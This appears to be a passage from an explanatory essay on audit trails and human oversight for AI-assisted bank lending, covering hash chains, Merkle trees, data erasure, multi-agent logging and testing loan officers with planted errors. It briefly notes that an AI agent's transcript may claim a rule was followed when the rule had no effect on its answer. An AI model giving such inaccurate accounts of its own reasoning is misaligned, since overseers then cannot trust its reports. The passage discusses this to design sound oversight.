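If someone changes entry 2 to "Officer approves loan", its digest will no longer be c94a, and the mismatch with entry 3 will reveal the change. To hide it, they would have to recalculate every later digest. A person who controls the whole log could do this in moments, or delete the last few entries and leave a shorter chain that still looks valid. The chain therefore protects the bank's records only if someone outside that person's control, such as an external auditor, holds a copy of a recent digest.

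*Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (Kao, 2026) offers a proof that the final digest of a hash chain distinguishes between different lists of the same length. If two such lists ended in the same digest, tracing both backwards would lead to a step where different inputs gave the same digest. The hash function is supposed to make such inputs infeasible to find.

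Kao's proof seems to omit one case where the lists have different lengths. Someone could add entries at the start without changing the final digest if the last added entry had a digest equal to the chain's starting value, which is 0000 in the table. Finding such an entry should also be infeasible, and numbering the entries would reveal the addition.

A Merkle tree makes it easier to check a single record. The bank hashes each record, hashes the resulting digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. With eight records, the bank can prove that the baker's record is among them by supplying that record and three digests. An auditor recalculates the root from these and compares it with a copy that the bank published earlier. With 100,000 records, the bank would need to supply 17 digests. With the simple chain above, it would have to hand over every entry after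 the baker's, including other customers' details.

Beshane's prototype took only 97 milliseconds to build and sign a tree of 100,000 records, and about four microseconds to check that one record belonged to it.

A bank also has to decide how often to send a root to an outsider. If it sends one only at midnight, someone inside the bank has almost 13 hours to rewrite the baker's 11:04 entry. Kao suggests sending one after every event for the most serious decisions and in batches for routine ones, and says that batching cuts the cost by a factor of 10 to 100. The paper gives no data for that figure, which comes from the experience of Kao's company, and the company has applied for patents on parts of its system. A signed receipt for each decision would leave less time to rewrite an entry undetected, if someone outside the bank keeps the receipts.

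### What the digests can't prove

Neither a hash chain nor a Merkle tree can show that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the officer claims to have phoned the baker but didn't, the chain will preserve the false claim. Beshane notes that the prototype gets times, model identities and user identities from other software and doesn't check them. If that software reports model 4.2 when the bank was running 4.1, the signed record will name the wrong model.

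The digests also can't show that the record is complete. Numbered entries reveal a deletion from the middle of the log, but a decision that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbers. The bank would need an independent count to detect it. For example, if the post room sent 412 refusal letters in March and the log contains 409 refusals, three are missing.

A dishonest bank could also keep two valid chains and show one to its auditor and the other to a court. Each chain would pass every test on its own, so the auditor and the court would discover the deception only if they compared digests or if an independent witness had published them.

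### When the output can't be replayed

Language models often give different answers to the same question, because software usually picks each word partly at random. Solozobov argues, but doesn't test, that this makes it impossible to guarantee that such a model will repeat a decision. If a language model wrote the summary the officer read, the bank has to save that summary word for word.

The audit record also needs to save the conditions that produced the summary. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose AI assistant recommends a mortgage that its staff later judge unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was running, what standing instructions it had, which settings controlled the length and variety of its answers, and who had approved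 all this. In many organisations, that information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and emails.

Ojewale and colleagues also built a small program that puts such events into a hash chain. For each exchange with the model, it stores digests of the request and the answer, and can also store a short preview. This protects customers' privacy, but it isn't enough to reconstruct the decision in the baker's case, because nobody can recover the summary from its digest. The digest can only confirm that a saved copy of the summary is genuine.

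With the same model and settings, the investigator could still run the request 100 times. If 70 of the answers recommended refusal and 30 recommended approval, that would show the recommendation depended heavily on chance. But only the saved text shows which answer the officer saw.

Even a complete trail shows the order of events but not their causes, as Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge. If the bank changed the model's instructions on Monday and refusals rose on Tuesday, the new instructions are an obvious possible cause. To find out, someone would have to run the same applications with the old instructions and the new ones.

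### Recorded reasons and generated ones

The baker's record could contain several different reasons for the refusal. The points system lists her income and years in business as reasons. The officer typed that her income was too low for the repayments. If the bank asked a language model for an explanation, the model might write that her sales were unstable.

The bank should label each reason with its source, because different sources are evidence of different things. The reasons from the points system describe how she lost points. The officer's note is evidence of what the officer considered, though people can misremember this, as the pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study did. The language model's paragraph is good evidence of what the officer read, but it may not describe how anyone reached the decision, so it doesn't belong in the field for principal reasons.

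The record should also show when each reason was given. If the baker complains and the bank then asks a model to explain the refusal, the bank should store the answer as a new entry with that day's date. Otherwise the investigator could mistake an explanation written in November for the bank's reasoning in March.

Experts disagree about how much of an AI agent's reasoning to keep. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in guidance published with the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, advise developers to log reasoning traces, including plans that the agent rejected. Solozobov would instead record the agent's task, what it was allowed to do and which rules it checked, without a full transcript. Solozobov is concerned that a transcript may show a rule as followed when it had no effect on the model's answer.

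A bank can make its audit record more reliable by having ordinary software check the lending rules and log the results. A log entry such as "Debts exceed five times income: no, checked at 11:04:09" is much stronger evidence than an agent's claim that it considered the applicant's debts. The agent's transcript may still be worth keeping, because it could suggest what to investigate.

### Decisions spread over agents and suppliers

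Suppose one agent coordinates the baker's case by having a second agent fetch her bank statements, a third query the credit bureau and a fourth draft the refusal. If each agent logs only its own work, the investigator may have four accurate logs but be unable to tell which bank statement affected the outcome. Guda and colleagues found that they had to record the messages between agents, because separate records of each model's work didn't show how one agent's findings had influenced another's.

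Each entry should include the case number and identify the entry that triggered it, because clock times alone don't reliably show the order of events. If the credit bureau's clock is two minutes slow, its answer will appear to have arrived before the bank asked the question.

Tallam would also record the whole chain of people and agents who passed on the task, and what each was allowed to do. This can help even when some records are missing. Suppose the entries from the agent that fetched the bank statements are gone, but the coordinating agent's entry shows that that agent was only allowed to read documents. If the bank's software enforced that limit, the investigator can conclude that it didn't send the refusal. The coordinating agent's entry also shows that a request went out, so the investigator knows that records are missing.

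Tallam tested this kind of reconstruction on 1,000 artificial workflows after removing some of the records. The reconstruction never ruled out an action that had taken place, and extra records never made its conclusions less precise. This shows that the method works when the surviving records are accurate, but records from a real bank would probably contain mistakes as well as gaps.

Someone also has to make sure these records fit together. Bengio and colleagues give this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

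A bank usually can't make an outside AI supplier reveal how its model works or hand over its internal logs, but it can record exactly what it sent and what came back. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that suppliers could also publish signed references to their own records, with a few details such as the model's version. An auditor could then confirm that the supplier's records match the bank's without seeing any trade secrets. These references will be of little use if the supplier deletes the records they point to, so the bank's contract should specify how long the supplier must keep those records.

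A version name may not be enough either, since suppliers can update a model without renaming it after a bank starts using it. The bank could run the same 50 test applications every week and save the results. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the model had changed.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, but deleting an entry from a hash-chained audit log breaks the chain. Solozobov suggests several ways around this, though they rest on one author's reading of the law, not a regulator's.

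The simplest option is to put only a digest of the baker's data in the chain and keep the data itself somewhere the bank can delete it. After deletion, the chain still passes its checks, but the investigator can no longer see what the baker's income was, so the record is much less useful.

Beshane points out that a digest doesn't hide information that is easy to guess, so Solozobov seems too optimistic in saying that storing digests instead of personal data satisfies the legal duty to keep as little of that data as possible. If the bank stored a digest of the baker's income alone, anyone who saw it could hash every whole-dollar income up to $500,000 in about a second and see which one matched. The bank can prevent this by attaching a long random number to the income before hashing it, but it would have to keep that number secret and delete it when it deletes the data.

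Another method is to encrypt each customer's data with a separate key and put the encrypted data in the chain. Authorised staff can read the data for as long as the bank keeps the key. To erase the baker's data, the bank destroys her key, which leaves the chain intact but makes her data unreadable. This suits a bank that expects complaints, because each customer's data stays readable until the bank has to erase it. But it works only if the bank destroys every copy of the key, including backups, and a regulator might not accept unreadable data as erased.

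Tallam notes that if a bank deletes all records after a certain number of years, it must either keep enough of the old digests to check the rest of the chain or accept that nobody can verify anything from before a certain date.

The records also contain information about the reviewers. Solozobov's schema replaces officers' names with codes by default, so an analyst can study overrides without knowing who made them, but an investigator with permission can still look up officer 2093. Ojewale and colleagues warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse to surveil workers. They recommend also logging who looks at the records, so that there is a trace if, for example, the head of lending opens one officer's file 30 times in a week.

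## How can records show whether reviewers' trust is well placed?

A bank's audit records show how often loan officers override a model, but not whether they override it in the right cases. To find that out, the bank also has to know which recommendations were wrong. A good model makes so few mistakes that an officer may see only about ten in two or three weeks, which is too few to judge anyone by. Real bombs and guns are also too rare to judge airport screeners by, so airports plant fake ones.

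### What an override rate leaves out

Suppose three officers each review 1,000 recommendations and override ten of them, a rate of 1%.

| | Wrong recommendations received | Wrong ones overridden | Right ones overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Officer B | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Officer C | 100 | 10 | 0 |

Officer A caught every error. Officer B caught none and rejected ten good recommendations. Officer C made only good overrides but let 90 errors through. The override rate still puts an upper limit on the errors an officer caught, since each one caught requires an override. If the bank learns from a separate test that the model is wrong 10% of the time, an officer with a 1% override rate must have missed at least nine errors in ten.

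The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), seems to have recognised this in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), the ICO wanted firms to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system only if they also can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends looking at the quality of overrides, how often reviewers escalate cases, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes.

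### Adding outcomes and second opinions

Repayment records will eventually show which approvals were mistakes. For refusals, the bank needs a second opinion from an experienced officer, who should see the file as it stood at the time but not the model's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

Rechecking every file would be expensive, so suppose the bank rechecks all of an officer's overrides but only a random tenth of the recommendations the officer accepted.

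| | Overridden | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations | 30 | 970 |
| Rechecked | 30 | 97 |
| Found to be wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Estimated number wrong | 12 | 20 |

The officer accepted an estimated 20 of 32 wrong recommendations, or 63%, and rejected 18 of 968 right ones, or 2%. The bank had rechecked only a tenth of the accepted files, and an analyst who forgot this would count only 2 of 14 wrong recommendations as accepted, or 14%, and think the officer was excellent at catching errors.

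Even the correct estimate is very uncertain, because it depends on two errors in 97 files. The true number of wrong recommendations among the 970 could plausibly be from 2 to 70, so the officer could have accepted between 14% and 85% of all the wrong recommendations.

Second opinions can also be wrong. Suppose 20 recommendations in 1,000 are wrong and the second officer misjudges 5% of files. That officer will catch about 19 of the 20 errors but will also object to about 49 good recommendations, so most of the objections will be mistaken. The bank could ask a third person to settle the disagreements.

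Records of time spent are easier to collect but harder to interpret. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether reviews get shorter while approval rates stay the same, whether reviewers take no longer over more complex work, and whether they disagree with the system less over time. Any of these could mean that attention is fading, but officers also get faster with practice and should disagree less if the model improves. I would see stronger evidence of fading attention in an officer spending the same four minutes on a salaried applicant as on a bakery with three loans and seasonal sales.

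Comparing officers is fair only if they get similar files. An officer who handles all the self-employed applicants will probably see more of the model's mistakes and should override it more often. Assigning files at random would solve this, though the bank might lose the benefit of specialists.

### How many errors are enough?

If 2% of recommendations are wrong, 500 reviews will contain about ten errors. If an officer accepts six of them, the estimated rate of over-reliance is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%. The officer might catch as many as three in four errors or as few as one in eight.

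If the officer accepts 60 out of 100 errors, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. At 40 files a day, an officer would need 125 working days to see 100 natural errors, and the bank would have to recheck all 5,000 files to find them. If the bank planted errors in 2% of files, the officer would take just as long to see 100, but the bank would already know the right answers. Planting errors in 4% of files would halve the time.

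A bank can learn about its whole team much sooner. Twenty officers with 500 reviews each will together see about 200 errors in two or three weeks. If they accept 120, the interval for the share of errors the team accepts is about 53% to 67%, or somewhat wider if officers differ a lot. Ranking the officers takes far more data. If one officer accepts 60 of 100 planted errors and another accepts 50, the difference could easily be chance.

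### What airports have learned from planted threats

Airport security officers who inspect X-ray images of baggage rarely see a real bomb. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the officer presses a button to report a threat, the software immediately shows whether the threat was one it had added. If it was, the officer inspects the X-ray again with the added image removed.

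Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years, to find out how many tests it takes to tell good officers from bad ones. They used reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between officers rather than luck. A common minimum is 0.7, but researchers recommend at least 0.8 if a score has consequences for the officer, such as compulsory retraining.

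The airport's data closely followed a standard formula for how reliability changes when a test becomes *k* times as long:

new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Averaged over the eight half-years, an officer needed about 125 tests for a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. The airport's officers took an average of 345 tests every six months, which was enough for 0.7 or 0.8 but not for 0.9. A loan officer who reviews 40 files a day, with planted errors in 2% of them, would see only four planted errors a week and need more than a year to reach 214. The number required would also change if loan officers differ from each other more or less than airport staff do.

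The tests became less informative over time. In the first half-year, 93 tests were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but the last half-year required 189. Officers had got better at finding planted threats, so their scores differed less. They may have become more skilled, or they may have come to recognise the images, since the airport had to replace only some of them each year. Buser and colleagues couldn't distinguish between these explanations. They advise replacing the easiest images once officers find about 90% of them.

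Officers' scores on planted threats do seem to reflect their ability to find real ones. The airport also paid people to try to smuggle weapons through security, and an officer whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing one of these covert tests. But officers found a smaller share of the smuggled weapons than of the planted threats, so an officer who finds 90% of planted threats probably finds fewer than 90% of real ones. An earlier study by Mitroff and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one set of data and none in another.

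One likely reason for the gap is that some planted threats look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 airport officers to rate 600 of these images. About a third had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a bomb that passed through the heel of a shoe or a gun lying on top of a small purse. The same researchers then tested the images on 83 other officers in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025). Threats at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to spot, but the effect was small. They estimated that without this flaw, officers would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%.

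### Planting errors in loan files

A bank would have to make its planted errors look like the model's own. Yin, Su and Li (2026) describe two ways to do this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. The bank could alter correct recommendations, which is easy to do in large numbers but may produce mistakes the model would never make. Or it could reuse old cases in which someone corrected the model's mistake. These cases are realistic, but the bank may not have many, and nearly all the errors it knows about will be bad approvals. A test built only from these cases wouldn't show whether officers catch wrongful refusals like the baker's.

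Planted files also take up officers' time. At 12 minutes each, 100 files would take 20 hours. The bank also has to stop planted refusals from reaching real customers. It has to mark the planted files in its records so that nobody later mistakes them for real decisions, and keep the mark hidden from officers.

The tests may also change the behaviour they measure. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and airports plant threats partly to counteract this. If a model is wrong in 1% of cases and the bank plants errors in another 4%, officers will meet five times as many errors and may pay more attention. That is good for customers, but the scores won't show how officers would do without the tests. Officers may also relax when they learn that a case isn't a test. Buser and colleagues warn that airport staff who learn that a bag contains no planted threat may wrongly assume that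 it contains no threat at all.

Official guidance supports trying this in other fields. ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, lists as an option "mystery shopping", in which testers give reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether they disagree. But I know of no published results from a bank that has planted errors among its loan recommendations.

### Asking for the reviewer's judgement first

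A bank could use a set of known errors to test changes to the way its officers work. For example, it could have officers record their own decision before they see the model's. Someone who has already thought about a file should be harder to mislead, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to make people think harder. People looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The AI suggested a wrong ingredient for a quarter of the photographs. In these cases, people who simply saw the AI's suggestion and explanation chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the three designs.

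That is a useful improvement, but people with no AI did much better on the same photographs, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time, compared with 27% for those using the three designs and 8% for those given the ordinary explanations. The three designs also did not improve accuracy across all the photographs. Judging by the averages, people did roughly five percentage points worse when the AI was right, which cancelled out the gain. People also tended to like and trust the AI less in the conditions where they resisted its mistakes better, so a bank that chose a design by asking its officers which they preferred might pick the wrong one.

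*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite effect on over-reliance. In the study, 298 people predicted whether each of 15 university students would graduate or drop out. An AI also made predictions, four of which were wrong. About half the participants saw the AI's prediction straight away, and the others made their own first and could change it after seeing the AI's.

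People who decided first accepted more of the wrong predictions. Their odds of accepting one were about 1.6 times as high, which would raise an acceptance rate of 50% to 61%. They also took longer to complete the whole study, 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the conflict. In the first, anyone who looked carefully at the photograph could see the bread the AI had missed. In the second, a student's grades and family background left the answer in doubt, and people's first predictions were right only 67% of the time. People who are unsure have good reason to defer to an AI that disagrees. Buçinca and colleagues also found no clear differences among their three designs, so their main result combines all of them and is weaker evidence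 for deciding first in particular. The newer result depends on only four wrong predictions, and the participants had no money or job at stake.

Judging whether the baker will repay a loan is like the student task, and noticing that the model has misread her income is like the meal task. A bank could therefore get different results for these two kinds of error, so it should plant errors of both kinds.

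A bank could run the test by randomly choosing, for each file, whether the officer decides before or after seeing the model's output. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in over-reliance from 60% to 50%, it would need about 390 planted errors in each group. With 20 officers each reviewing 40 files a day, and errors planted in 2% of files, that would take about ten weeks. Spillner and colleagues think that asking people to decide first may be more useful for studying how they use an AI than for everyday work. The bank could ask officers to decide first on only a sample of files, which would also give it the initial judgements it needs to calculate the switch fraction.

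### Feedback and training

Planted errors also let a bank give officers immediate feedback, which they almost never get on real loans. An officer who approves a planted bad loan could learn of the mistake the same afternoon instead of 18 months later. The airport officers had this kind of feedback and their scores rose over the years, but without a comparison group we can't tell whether the feedback was the cause. A bank could give feedback to half its officers and see whether they did better than the other half on planted errors of a kind they hadn't seen before.

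Training could also use known errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including cases where the system is known to be wrong, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends teaching people which errors to expect and how to tell fluent writing from correct writing. These recommendations are proposals rather than results. Buçinca and colleagues write that making doctors stop and think during a diagnosis has improved accuracy more than teaching them about their biases beforehand.

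Any gain may also fade. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson in which judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk assessment tool, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. The bank should repeat its tests some months later, with new cases.

### Why better AI can make careful review cost more

Training won't help much if officers have no reason to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who study business operations at the Wharton School, argue that this problem gets worse as AI improves. When a system is nearly always right, careful checking rarely changes a decision, so a reviewer who is paid for correct decisions earns almost as much by accepting everything. Dell'Acqua's recruiter experiment tested a similar idea.

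Suppose a careful check of a file catches every error, and an officer will do one only if it earns them at least $1 on average. That average gain is the bonus for a correct decision multiplied by the model's error rate, so the bonus has to rise as the model improves.

| Model's error rate | Bonus per correct decision | Cost for 40 files |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $400 |
| 1% | $100 | $4,000 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $40,000 |

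According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational manager might delay the new AI, rely on it entirely and accept its occasional failures, or choose a less reliable one that keeps people alert.

Yin, Su and Li proved more generally that the payment must grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, under any scheme based only on how accurate the decisions turn out to be. A bank might, for instance, pay a bonus only for a perfect month, or check only a random sample of decisions. The payment may grow much more slowly than in the table, however. For a reviewer who doesn't mind risk, the minimum payment in their proof only doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

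Their remedy is to pay reviewers for catching planted errors. If the bank plants errors in 2% of files and pays $50 for each one caught, checking is worth an average of $1 per file, however good the model is. An officer who caught them all would earn an average of $40 a day. Yin, Su and Li tested the scheme on survey and protein data, but with simulated reviewers who behaved as the theory assumes. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) reports that incentives can reduce over-reliance in real people. The bonus in that study varied with the AI's confidence, so that bonus would work less well with a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

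The argument assumes that the employer can't see how hard reviewers work and can't fine them, and that reviewers care only about money and effort. But many loan officers would presumably check a file because they take pride in their work or fear being blamed for a disaster. The argument also assumes that reviewers know the model's error rate. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines what happens when they misjudge it, which seems closer to real life.

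The theory also assumes that reviewers can't predict which recommendations are wrong. If officers knew that the model was weak on self-employed applicants, they could concentrate on those files, where checking is more useful. Bastani and Cachon therefore prefer an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others to one that is equally reliable at everything.

I think the most serious omission in Yin, Su and Li's version is the possibility that a reviewer will turn a right decision into a wrong one. Under their scheme, a real officer could collect every $50 bonus by rejecting every recommendation. To prevent this, the bank would also have to include cases where it knows the model is right, and reduce the bonus when officers reject those.

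### When measuring reviewers does harm

Officers may reasonably object to a system that times their work and includes errors meant to trick them. Some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores on planted threats, and EU rules require extra training for those who score too low. This can be unfair when the scores are based on few tests. Suppose a bank retrains anyone who accepts more than half of ten planted errors. An officer who accepts 40% in the long run would have about a one in six chance of being retrained. With 100 planted errors, the chance would be less than 2%.

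Yin, Su and Li call for transparent policies, fair wages and respect for workers' autonomy. The airport's staff knew about the planted threats, and a bank could likewise tell its officers that some files contain tests without saying which ones. Until it has enough data, the bank could also use the results only to judge the review process, not to decide individual officers' pay or promotion.

People also adapt to whatever their employer measures. An officer judged on time spent per file can leave a file open during a phone call. An officer with an override target can change a few loans by a trivial amount. Officers who sit together may warn each other about a planted file. A speed target can discourage overrides, because overriding the model usually takes longer than agreeing with it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that employers who also measure output make sure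 overrides don't damage a reviewer's career.

Officers might also respond to tests by becoming more suspicious of all recommendations. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that after the tests begin, officers reject an extra 10% of both the right and the wrong recommendations. They would catch two more errors and reject 98 more good recommendations. The bank's score for planted errors would improve, but the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong recommendation did at least 49 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.
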